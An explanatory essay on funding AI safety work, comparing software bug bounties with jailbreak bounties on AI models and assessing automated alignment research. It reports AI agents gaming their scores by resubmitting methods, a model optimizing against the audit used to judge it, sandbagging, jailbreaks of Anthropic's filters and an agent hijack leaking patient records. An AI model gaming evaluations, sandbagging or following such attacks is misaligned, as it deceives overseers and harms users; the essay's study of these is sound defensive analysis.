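These shares look very small beside Charles Jones's estimate of how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He made the estimate in the 2025 paper in which he raised the idea of a GPU tax. He starts with the value that American policymakers typically place on preventing one death, about $10 million. Economists work out this figure from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

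At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the country gave up roughly 4 percent of a year's output to reduce a risk of death that he puts at about 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI is at least as large, spending a similar amount to reduce it would not be strange.

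But a large risk justifies spending only if the spending reduces it. One percent of American output is about $900 per person each year, or $9,000 over a decade. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, spending that much would be worthwhile if it cut each person's chance of being killed by at least 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.91 percent. Jones uses a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1 percent of output a year is justified under many assumptions, even if people place no value on future generations. If the risk is tiny or the spending barely reduces it, the best amount to spend can be zero.

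Jones's figure, one percent of American output, is more than $300 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year, and at the 11 percent adjusted operating margin that thezvi reports, its operating profit would be about $7 billion. The combined profits of several such companies would still fall far short of $300 billion, so anyone who accepts Jones's figure should expect most of the money to come from taxes. His argument also applies to any measure that reduces the risk, including slower development, and it doesn't show that safety researchers could use $300 billion well.

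### What limits safety research

More cash would probably help at the current scale of funding. The AI Safety Fund chose its latest grantees from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but a fund of about $10 million must also turn down good ones.

Much larger sums would also be harder to distribute. If safety funders received $3.8 billion from Anthropic's staff and the company's matching donations, and gave it out in grants of the Alignment Project's average size, they would have to make about 6,300 grants, roughly 100 times as many as the project made in its first round. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant to the project, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

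There may also be too few experienced people. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 experts to compete with AI systems. They required at least one year of work on technical AI safety and a paper on a relevant problem, and the recruits had an average of 2.5 years' experience. A fund can pay for fellowships and professorships, but it can't hire many people with ten years' experience because few have worked in the field that long.

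Superalignment had about 25 staff and a company co-founder in charge, but Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Higher salaries would not have solved that, so a developer that wants to help such a team should promise computing power as well as money.

Researchers outside the companies also have trouble getting access to the most capable models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's grant to the Alignment Project as support for independent research and conceptual work that people can do outside frontier developers. Such work is valuable, partly because outsiders may try ideas that the companies neglect, but access could help researchers who study a model's internal workings more than a larger grant would.

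Gan's findings support committing to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work. Among the rules he tested that give safety research a constant share of computing power, committing this early has little downside unless safety research also speeds up capability research. However, his model doesn't include the years it takes to train people.

### Using computing power to do research

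AI systems can now replace some of the researchers that developers can't hire quickly, even with more money. Chen and colleagues gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one well-known problem, such as deception or obeying jailbreaks, and a small open-weight model to fix. The agents read the existing research, devised a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received its scores on three to five public tests. They repeated this for up to 48 hours.

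The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. If a model scored 60 percent before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. They combined the scores from the tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests but none on a third would therefore score zero. This stopped the agents from concentrating on the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

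The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems the researchers studied. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. Human experts each spent up to eight hours writing a proposal for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Each AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human experts earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one expert's work. The agents' work was cheap, although these figures exclude the cost of the chips used to train and test the models.

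The comparison is unfair to the human experts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The experts couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck. A safer conclusion is that the agents can search through many promising methods for people to refine.

The agents also relied heavily on published ideas. On sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on one existing approach. When the researchers removed the initial review of published work, which they tried only once, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29 percent. Starting the agents from an expert's specific idea made no difference. Money spent on computing power can therefore buy a fast search through known ideas, but somebody still has to fund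 the research that produces new ones.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This is impressive for such a short project, but the early version had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same audit the researchers used to judge the result.

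The agents need a test to improve against, and nobody has a test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody has seen yet. People who can anticipate such behaviour and design good tests may therefore become more valuable as agents become cheaper. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but an agent that tried harder to cheat might hide it better.

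Alignment research also includes questions that no simple test can settle, such as whether a model would behave well in a situation its developer can't safely create. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI agents research such questions, their work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

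More money could make this problem worse. Suppose experts can check 200 research findings a year. They could check all 100 findings that human researchers produce, but only 2 percent of the 10,000 that agents might produce with a larger computing budget. A developer that relied on the unchecked findings might release a dangerous model, wrongly believing that researchers had solved a safety problem. Funders should therefore spend more on checking when they spend more on computing power.

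### When the industry pays the researchers

Researchers may avoid questions that would embarrass the companies they depend on. The AI Safety Fund had some protection against this at first, because the independent Meridian Institute ran it. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's organisation, took over the fund, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The grants may be just as good, but a researcher who hopes for another one now has to apply to the industry. A charity that holds Anthropic shares has a similar conflict of interest, which it could avoid by selling them as soon as it received them.

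British gambling companies, for comparison, used to have to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but each could choose how much, and some gave as little as £1. Critics also worried that companies could influence research through their donations. In April 2025 the government replaced these contributions with a compulsory levy of 0.1 to 1.1 percent of what companies keep after paying out winnings, so companies can no longer reduce their payments if they dislike the research findings. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with a fifth going to research through a public funding body.

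A levy on AI developers could provide the same protection, but it would be harder to enforce. A gambling company needs a British licence to serve customers in Britain, and the government can measure its takings there. An AI developer could avoid some levies by training its models abroad. Researchers can also learn a lot about gambling harm from patients and surveys without a company's help, whereas AI researchers with independent money from a levy might still need the developer's permission to study its model.

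Industry and government share control of the Health Effects Institute, which was founded in the United States in 1980 to study air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding. One committee chooses the studies and another reviews the results, which the institute publishes whichever side they favour. In the 1990s, industry groups challenged two major studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main findings, even though carmakers had helped pay for the reanalysis.

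AI developers could fund a similar institute jointly with a government, but they have less reason to accept its findings. Carmakers already faced binding pollution rules, so they benefited from evidence that their regulator would trust. No American regulator has comparable power to set safety standards for AI models. The reanalysis also took about three years, and a developer might replace a model several times in that period. The institute's researchers got their data from the scientists who did the original studies, while researchers studying a private AI model would need access from one of the companies funding them. An AI institute would therefore need a legal right to test models as well as a guaranteed income.

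## What software bug bounties show about paying for flaws

Google has paid outsiders for reports of security flaws since at least 2013, so bounties have a longer record than most of the safety funding described above. Nearly all of that record is about conventional software flaws rather than harmful model behaviour. It can still show whether higher rewards bring in reports of more serious flaws, and how much work a company takes on when it invites public reports.

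### Google's pay rise of 2024

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme for the first time in about a decade. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important products barely changed. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) measured the effects in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Finifter and colleagues had studied the Chrome and Firefox browser bounties in 2013, but a single large increase on a known date gives a clearer test of the effect of higher rewards.

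The researchers counted 957 separate flaws that 487 people reported to the main programme between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted flaws rather than reports because most reports don't identify a flaw and several may describe the same one. They left out flaws found through special grants and events. For comparison, they used 367 flaws from two smaller Google programmes whose price lists had stayed about the same since 2022. One covered abuse of Google's products and the other covered its open-source software.

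They then calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. In the main programme, the number of flaws rose 37 percent, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, while the average payment rose 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing 37 by 177 gives an elasticity of 0.21, so doubling the average payment would bring in about 20 percent more flaws.

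| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, main programme | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5 | 5.7 | 278% | 128% | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Most sensitive systems | 0.3 | 3.3 | 900% | 124% | 7.2 (2.2 to 32.4) |
| All, comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | 11% | 76% | 0.14 (−0.7 to 1.8) |

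With an elasticity of 0.21, extra flaws are expensive because Google also pays more for the flaws it would have received anyway. On these figures, its monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 for 13 more flaws. Each additional flaw therefore cost roughly $11,500, more than seven times the old average payment. In the most sensitive systems, Google had been receiving only about one flaw every three months, so it spent little extra on flaws it would have received anyway. Each additional flaw there cost about $17,600, close to the new average payment of $16,600. A company therefore gets more for its money by raising rewards only where it receives few reports.

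The elasticity of 7.2 is uncertain because people had found so few flaws in the most sensitive systems before the rise. If they had found twice as many for the same payments, the elasticity would have been about 3.2, still far higher than the figure for all flaws.

### Whether the money caused the increase

A rise after July 2024 could have had other causes, so Wang and colleagues ran several tests. In one, they fitted a straight line to the monthly counts before the change and another to the counts after it, then measured the gap between the lines in July. The gap was 13 flaws, but with only six months of data after the change, the plausible range ran from a fall of 3 to a rise of 29. They also tested for a change in the line's slope, because people may need months to find a flaw after they start looking. The slope got steeper, but chance alone could produce a change that large about one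 time in eleven. A third test gave strong evidence that something had changed in July, but it can't identify the cause.

The comparison programmes grew by 11 percent, which suggests that some of the main programme's growth would have happened anyway. If the main programme would also have grown by 11 percent without the higher rewards, those rewards account for about 9 of the 13 extra flaws a month. The comparison is rough because the programmes cover different software and few people move between them.

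Google also opened a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, with rewards similar to the new ones. Cloud flaws had made up about 40 percent of the main programme, and the researchers counted the two programmes as one. When they excluded cloud flaws, the total no longer rose, so publicity for the cloud programme may explain part of the overall increase. A large grant may also have drawn some of the best people away from the rest of the main programme that December, which would hide a real rise.

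The increase in valuable flaws held up in this check. Flaws in the most sensitive systems jumped by about two a month in July, which would rarely happen by chance. Exceptional reports increased more gradually. The evidence is weaker for flaws that Google's staff rated high or critical in severity, which rose by about 5.6 a month, because neither test based on fitted lines linked the rise to July. Google's tiers describe the system an attacker could reach, while its severity ratings describe how bad the attack would be. The pay rise clearly drew people towards more important systems, but it is less clear that they found worse attacks there.

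The average payment also rose by 76 percent in the comparison programmes, although their price lists hadn't changed. People may have reported more valuable flaws. If that happened in the main programme too, part of the 177 percent increase reflects more valuable flaws rather than higher prices, and people respond to higher pay somewhat more strongly than an elasticity of 0.21 suggests.

All the researchers worked at Google and used its private records, so outsiders can't easily check the results. They also acknowledge that no other large programme they knew of raised its rewards in the same period, so some of the extra effort may have come from people who would otherwise have searched for flaws in other companies' products. If every company raised its rewards at once, each would probably gain less than Google did.

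### Who found the extra flaws

After the pay rise, people who had already reported to Google found fewer flaws in total, but more in the most sensitive systems and more that earned exceptional ratings. The share of flaws in ordinary Google applications fell by about half, which suggests that experienced people moved to better-paid targets.

Most of the growth in the total came from a small group of very productive newcomers. The number of people who joined each month barely changed, and most of them never found a valid flaw. A safety bounty that attracted 1,000 more testers might therefore gain less than one that attracted ten excellent ones, although nobody can pick out the ten in advance.

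Wang and colleagues continued their counts to September 2025. The total kept growing, but so did the comparison programmes' total, partly because Google had added AI products to its abuse bounty. Other companies had raised their rewards by then, and AI tools had made it easier to search for flaws, so nobody can say how much of the later growth came from the 2024 increase in rewards. Flaws in the most sensitive systems became less common again in late 2025. People may have already found the easier ones, in which case part of the effect of higher pay was that they found flaws sooner.

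### Cost against in-house testing, and duplicate discoveries

At the new rate, Google would pay about $1.8 million more a year than before and receive reports of about 155 more flaws. If a security engineer costs $300,000 a year, Google could hire six for the same money. To match the extra bounties, each would have to find about 26 flaws a year that nobody else had reported. Engineers can also prevent flaws by reviewing designs, which bounty hunters can't do, but Google pays engineers even when they find nothing.

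This comparison assumes Google would have missed the reported flaws without the bounty. Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether the company's own engineers and tools would have found them. If those engineers and tools would have found half of the 155 flaws before any attacker did, Google would be paying $23,000 rather than $11,500 for each flaw it would otherwise have missed.

Duplicate discoveries also suggest whether attackers could find a flaw. If two honest people find the same flaw within a month, an attacker probably could too, so the company should fix it quickly. A report of a flaw that nobody else would find for ten years is worth much less. AI may make duplicates more common, because many people now search the same code with the same few tools. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data with about 30 billion installations, refused all vulnerability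 reports in July 2026 so that they could rest. Before they reopened, Stenberg, the project's founder, expected an unusually high share of duplicates among the reports that had built up.

### When a report costs almost nothing to write

curl's experience also shows how cheap AI-written reports can ruin a bounty. The project began offering rewards in April 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced. Over that time it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. For years more than 15 percent of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. Many of the rest were what Stenberg calls AI slop, reports that look professional but describe flaws that don't exist.

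Suppose a convincing report takes $200 worth of work to write, and a valid one earns $1,000. A bounty hunter will write one only if the chance that it is valid is above 20 percent. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $2, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent. But the company still needs a person to check each report. If each check costs $100, the company spends $500 on checking per valid report when 20 percent are valid, and $50,000 when 0.2 percent are.

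At the same $100 per report, curl's cost of checking would have risen from less than $670 for each real flaw to more than $2,000, well above its average reward. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund, paid curl's rewards for many years, but curl's maintainers checked the reports themselves. Even a company with unlimited money for rewards may run out of people who understand the code well enough to judge a report.

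Bounties alone don't explain the rise in reports to curl. Other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful rise over the same year, according to figures curl received from HackerOne. Stenberg suspects that rewards were a large part of the problem, but he doesn't know why curl was affected more than the others.

Before ending the bounty, curl had tried gentler measures. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Stenberg also considered charging a small fee for each report to discourage people who expected to be wrong. He rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

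### What GitHub and Google changed

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its bug bounty, but since 27 July 2026 it has paid much less through its public programme than through a permanent, invitation-only one (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

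Researchers qualify for an invitation with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without a good enough record on HackerOne can send only a limited number of reports to the public programme, up to four at first. This limit probably reduces slop more than the lower pay does. If a report costs $2 to write, a $250 reward makes it worth sending at any chance of success above 0.8 percent. With a limit of four, someone who is nearly always wrong soon has to stop, unless they can easily open new accounts.

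The design fits the evidence from Google that a few very productive people find many of the valuable flaws. It also carries a risk, because some of Google's best finders were newcomers. A skilled person who hasn't yet reported anything to GitHub would earn $10,000 for a critical flaw, a third of what an invited researcher would get, and might look for flaws elsewhere.

In March 2026 Google began requiring stronger proof for flaws reported through its open-source bug bounty programme, because many AI-generated reports contained invented ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs that hardly mattered for security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. It blamed a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid",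 and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

The programme was one of two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Its rewards had been steady for years when they studied it, so a company can be overwhelmed without raising its pay. The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested, because Google still accepts reports of attacks on its software supply chain, the tools and outside code that go into a product (TechRadar, *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, 2026).

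Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even though it had cut some rewards for flaws in Chrome, Kovacs reported. It now wants short reports that contain little more than a working demonstration of the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). A computer can run a demonstration and reject it if nothing happens, while a person has to read a long explanation. Developers could use the same method for the biology bounties described earlier by automatically rerunning each reported jailbreak on their fixed set of questions.

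### When most reports are good

Better AI tools soon gave curl a different problem. Reports dropped sharply after the bounty ended, but by May 2026 the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025. Nearly all showed signs of AI assistance, and the share describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 percent, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). About another 43 percent described bugs that weren't security problems but were still worth knowing about.

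The bounty had brought in about 13 confirmed vulnerabilities a year. In May Stenberg expected curl to publish at least 60 in 2026 without paying for any of them. In October he announced that the next release would fix 22, including the first that curl had rated high-severity since 2023. People evidently report flaws for reasons other than money, such as building a reputation or showing what their tools can do. This doesn't prove that rewards were useless, because the tools improved so much at the same time, and a bounty might have brought in even more reports. But when flaws become this easy to find, a project may receive reports of more real flaws than it can handle, whether it pays or not.

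Fixing real flaws takes much more work than rejecting false reports. For each real one, curl's team has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation for users. Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on reports and worried about his colleagues' health. The Internet Bug Bounty paused its payouts in 2026 for a similar reason. HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, as quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, then stopped paying rewards because it had relied on that money.

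A large company can expand its repairs faster than a volunteer project can. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar. AI can help write the repairs too, but people still have to check them. When researchers at the security company 1Password tested AI-written repairs, 49.3 percent left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. If 15 percent of reports are valid and a bounty attracts 1,000 more, engineers must reject 850 reports and repair 150 flaws. A company that raises its rewards without hiring more engineers may only lengthen its list of known, unfixed flaws.

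## What bounties on AI models have found

Companies have paid outsiders to attack AI models since 2022, but few have published detailed results. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which was testing safeguards for models it sells.

| Trial | Who could take part | Effort | Money | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT contest, 2022 | Registered users in most countries | Over 1,500 entries | Up to $10,000 in credits | Few new discoveries |
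| OLMo bounty, August 2024 | Visitors to a hacking conference | 495 people over two days | $7,400 paid | 200 reports, most of them sent back at first review |
| Anthropic's private bounty, published January 2025 | 405 invited people | 183 active, about 4,720 hours | $95,000 paid | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | One universal jailbreak |
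| Anthropic's later bounties, published January 2026 | Bounty participants | About 1.7 million queries | Top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 | 21 serious jailbreaks, five of them universal |

### Early contests

OpenAI ran its contest during ChatGPT's first month and asked users to report harmful or untruthful answers. The official rules, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), allowed at most twenty prizes of $500 in credits, for a total of $10,000, or less than $7 per entry. Seger and colleagues give the total as $20,000.

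OpenAI noted that the entries seemed to add little to what its own testers had already found. According to Levermore's 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, one researcher blamed this mainly on the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of the same problem. The rules support that explanation, since a third of the score was for suggesting new ways to gather feedback and another third for harms that could arise without anyone attacking the model. The contest did show OpenAI which attacks people tried most often, but it is weak evidence of what skilled and well-paid attackers could find. OpenAI had not released the entries when Levermore wrote, so outsiders couldn't check what it had learned or fixed.

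In August 2024, visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference could earn money by showing that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not behave as its documentation claimed. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the judges sent most of the 200 reports back at the first review, usually because a report gave only one example of a known problem. The judges wanted evidence of a systematic weakness, since a single bad answer could be chance.

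Some participants found this frustrating, so the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. People then produced so many single jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day. One security engineer who had started with single jailbreaks later demonstrated systematic failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

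The institute responded to successful reports by changing OLMo's documentation. A clearer warning can keep a lawyer from trusting a court case the model invented, but it won't stop someone who wants a harmful answer.

### Anthropic's private bounty

Anthropic's bounties tested its constitutional classifiers, which are AI filters separate from the main model. They check what the user types and what the model writes, and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

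In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked participants to find one method that would make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, but this estimate relies partly on their own reports, and the true figure could plausibly be between 3,200 and 7,400 hours.

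Nobody got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six, but none succeeded on more than five when the researchers required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic paid out $95,000 without finding a winner because it gave partial rewards for partial successes.

The filters refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, which made them too strict for any company to use. On the other hand, many of the best-scoring answers earned points from the automated grader without giving an attacker much useful help, so the partial successes make the filters look weaker than they were.

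Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues care most about universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project has many steps and a novice would need help with most of them. Their best participant got full answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a full answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6 percent of the time.

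This argument holds for a novice who depends on the model throughout. A trained chemist might need help with only one step, and a 60 percent chance of getting it would be alarming. The questions also varied in difficulty, with more than 30 reports succeeding on the easiest and only four on the hardest. Willison is therefore right that partial jailbreaks matter, especially when the attacker already has some expertise.

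### The public challenge and later versions

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

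Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and block new attacks. The grader's feedback would matter less to an attacker with enough scientific training to judge the answers.

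*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four later systems. In this table, a serious jailbreak got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight questions, and a universal one did so for all eight. The researchers left out queries from people the filters rarely blocked, because some participants may have been using their access for other purposes.

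| Version | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Serious jailbreaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 19 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

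The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final version had been no better than the oldest, testers would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. If it had been only as good as the version before it, the chance would have been about 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also changed half the questions and the reward structure before testing the last two versions, which makes comparisons with the first two less reliable.

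There is much stronger evidence that the final version refuses fewer requests and uses less computing power. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05 percent of requests. The 2025 prototype would have refused about 44 percent. The final version also needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the second version.

### Other contests, and results that are missing

OpenAI has run biology bounties with larger prizes, but its July 2026 announcement doubling its reward to $50,000 contains no results. It doesn't give the number of testers, the hours they spent or whether anyone had won. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed it, or to attract better testers to a newer model. These explanations imply very different things about how safe the models are, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement which is right.

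A participant, ndurner, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, attracted more than 600 submissions. One team examined the model's internal activity to explain why an attack worked, and found the same weakness in o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI had not published. Outsiders who can study an open model may therefore find flaws in a closed one from the same company.

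In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public contest to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants competed for money on an online platform. In one successful attack, a participant made a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan added attacks from the contest to public benchmarks, so developers who took no part can test their own agents against them. But a developer that trained an agent on these attacks could improve its score without making the agent much safer against new ones.

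### What it means when nobody wins

If N people independently try to break a model and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N. This is 5 percent when p is about 3/N, so if all N fail, we can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below roughly 3/N.

In Anthropic's private bounty, 183 active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each and failed to find a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three (3 divided by 183), a similar person putting in that much time would probably have less than a 1.6 percent chance of finding one. If 1,000 such people tried, as many as 16 might still succeed.

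The calculation is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Someone who spent 1,000 hours would make the equivalent of 38 average attempts. At 1.6 percent each, they would have a 47 percent chance of success, and probably more if they learned from their failures. Persistence also mattered in the public challenge, which would have had no winners if Anthropic had ended it after five days. If all 339 participants had joined by then, the same calculation would have suggested that fewer than 0.9 percent of such people could pass all eight levels, but two days later 1.2 percent had done so.

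Counting queries instead of people would make the result look more precise than it is. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final version, which would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 66,000 per query if the queries were independent. They aren't, because people adjust each query in response to the last. Even if they were, an attacker could use software to send 66,000 queries, although a developer that monitored its users would have a good chance of noticing.

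Differences in skill weaken the inference further. Suppose only five of the 183 participants were expert enough to have any chance, and each had a 30 percent chance of success. There would be a 17 percent chance that all five failed and the bounty had no winner. A government or criminal group that hired ten such experts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. This problem has already arisen with Anthropic's third version, in which no bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

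Low rewards may keep such experts away. The private bounty paid about $20 per hour of testing, far less than a good security engineer earns. A jailbreak qualified for payment once its answers were half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues accept that people might find more powerful attacks with better incentives. Rethink Priorities suggested prizes of up to $1 million, 20 times OpenAI's current reward for a biology jailbreak, for showing that a model has dangerous abilities its earlier testers had missed.

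A developer that wants to know whether determined experts could break its model needs to hire some, give them months to try, and publish how long they spent.

### Whether developers can fix what people find

An engineer can often fix a conventional software bug by correcting a few lines of code. Anthropic's testers found one such bug. A report that looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. The judges of the OLMo bounty similarly found that its safety filter was set more permissively than they had expected.

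Flaws in the models themselves are harder to fix. Seger and colleagues explain that developers often don't understand a model well enough to locate the cause of a failure, and that a model can't reliably distinguish a malicious instruction from ordinary text. Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data and may be impossible to remove completely. For this reason, Rethink Priorities expects safety bounties to achieve less than software bounties.

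Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can make such flaws rarer without removing them. After testers beat the separate filters, Cunningham and colleagues built one that reads each answer together with the question. The new filter halved the rate of serious jailbreaks, but it cost 50 percent more to run until they found cheaper designs. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find. The four that worked on the old filters took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one that worked on the new filter took 100 hours. The extra time gives a developer more chance to notice an attacker, but it won't stop one who is patient and careful.

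A partial fix can also hide the remaining danger. If engineers reduced the success rate of an agent hijack from 60 to 40 percent, the attack would fall below the 50 percent minimum in OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*. Developers should therefore keep measuring how often an old attack works instead of just marking it as fixed.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An imperfect defence still has some value if it leaves attackers with only the jailbreaks that reduce performance most, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find ones that reduce it less.

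Automated tests help developers check a fix quickly, but they can't replace human attackers. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, improved filters stopped more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, including types that weren't in the filters' training data. Yet within weeks, a participant in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that developers need to keep running human tests, because a filter can become too closely fitted to a limited set of automated tests.

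### What outside testers can't see

Bounty hunters mostly find the failures that a company pays them to look for. Anthropic gave its testers a fixed set of questions and chose ones whose answers would not be truly dangerous. It therefore has to assume that its filters work equally well on the questions it can't safely share. The results also come from a chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues leave open how well the filters would protect a model used in other ways.

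Other failures involve no attacker. McGregor and colleagues mention two cases in which lawyers gave courts citations that an AI system had invented. A jailbreak bounty would not have caught this, because the lawyers weren't trying to get around any safeguard. A tester who sees one invented citation also can't easily tell whether it is a rare mistake or happens every day across thousands of law firms. A company with records of how people use the model could investigate.

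Testers miss further problems when their access is limited. McGregor and colleagues think the OLMo testers might have done better if they had known how the organisers connected the model to its safety filter. Rethink Priorities suggested letting trusted bounty hunters see a model's internal activity and train it further. The gpt-oss contest, where participants had the model's weights, shows what they might do with such access. One of ndurner's findings there concerned sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability when it detects a test.

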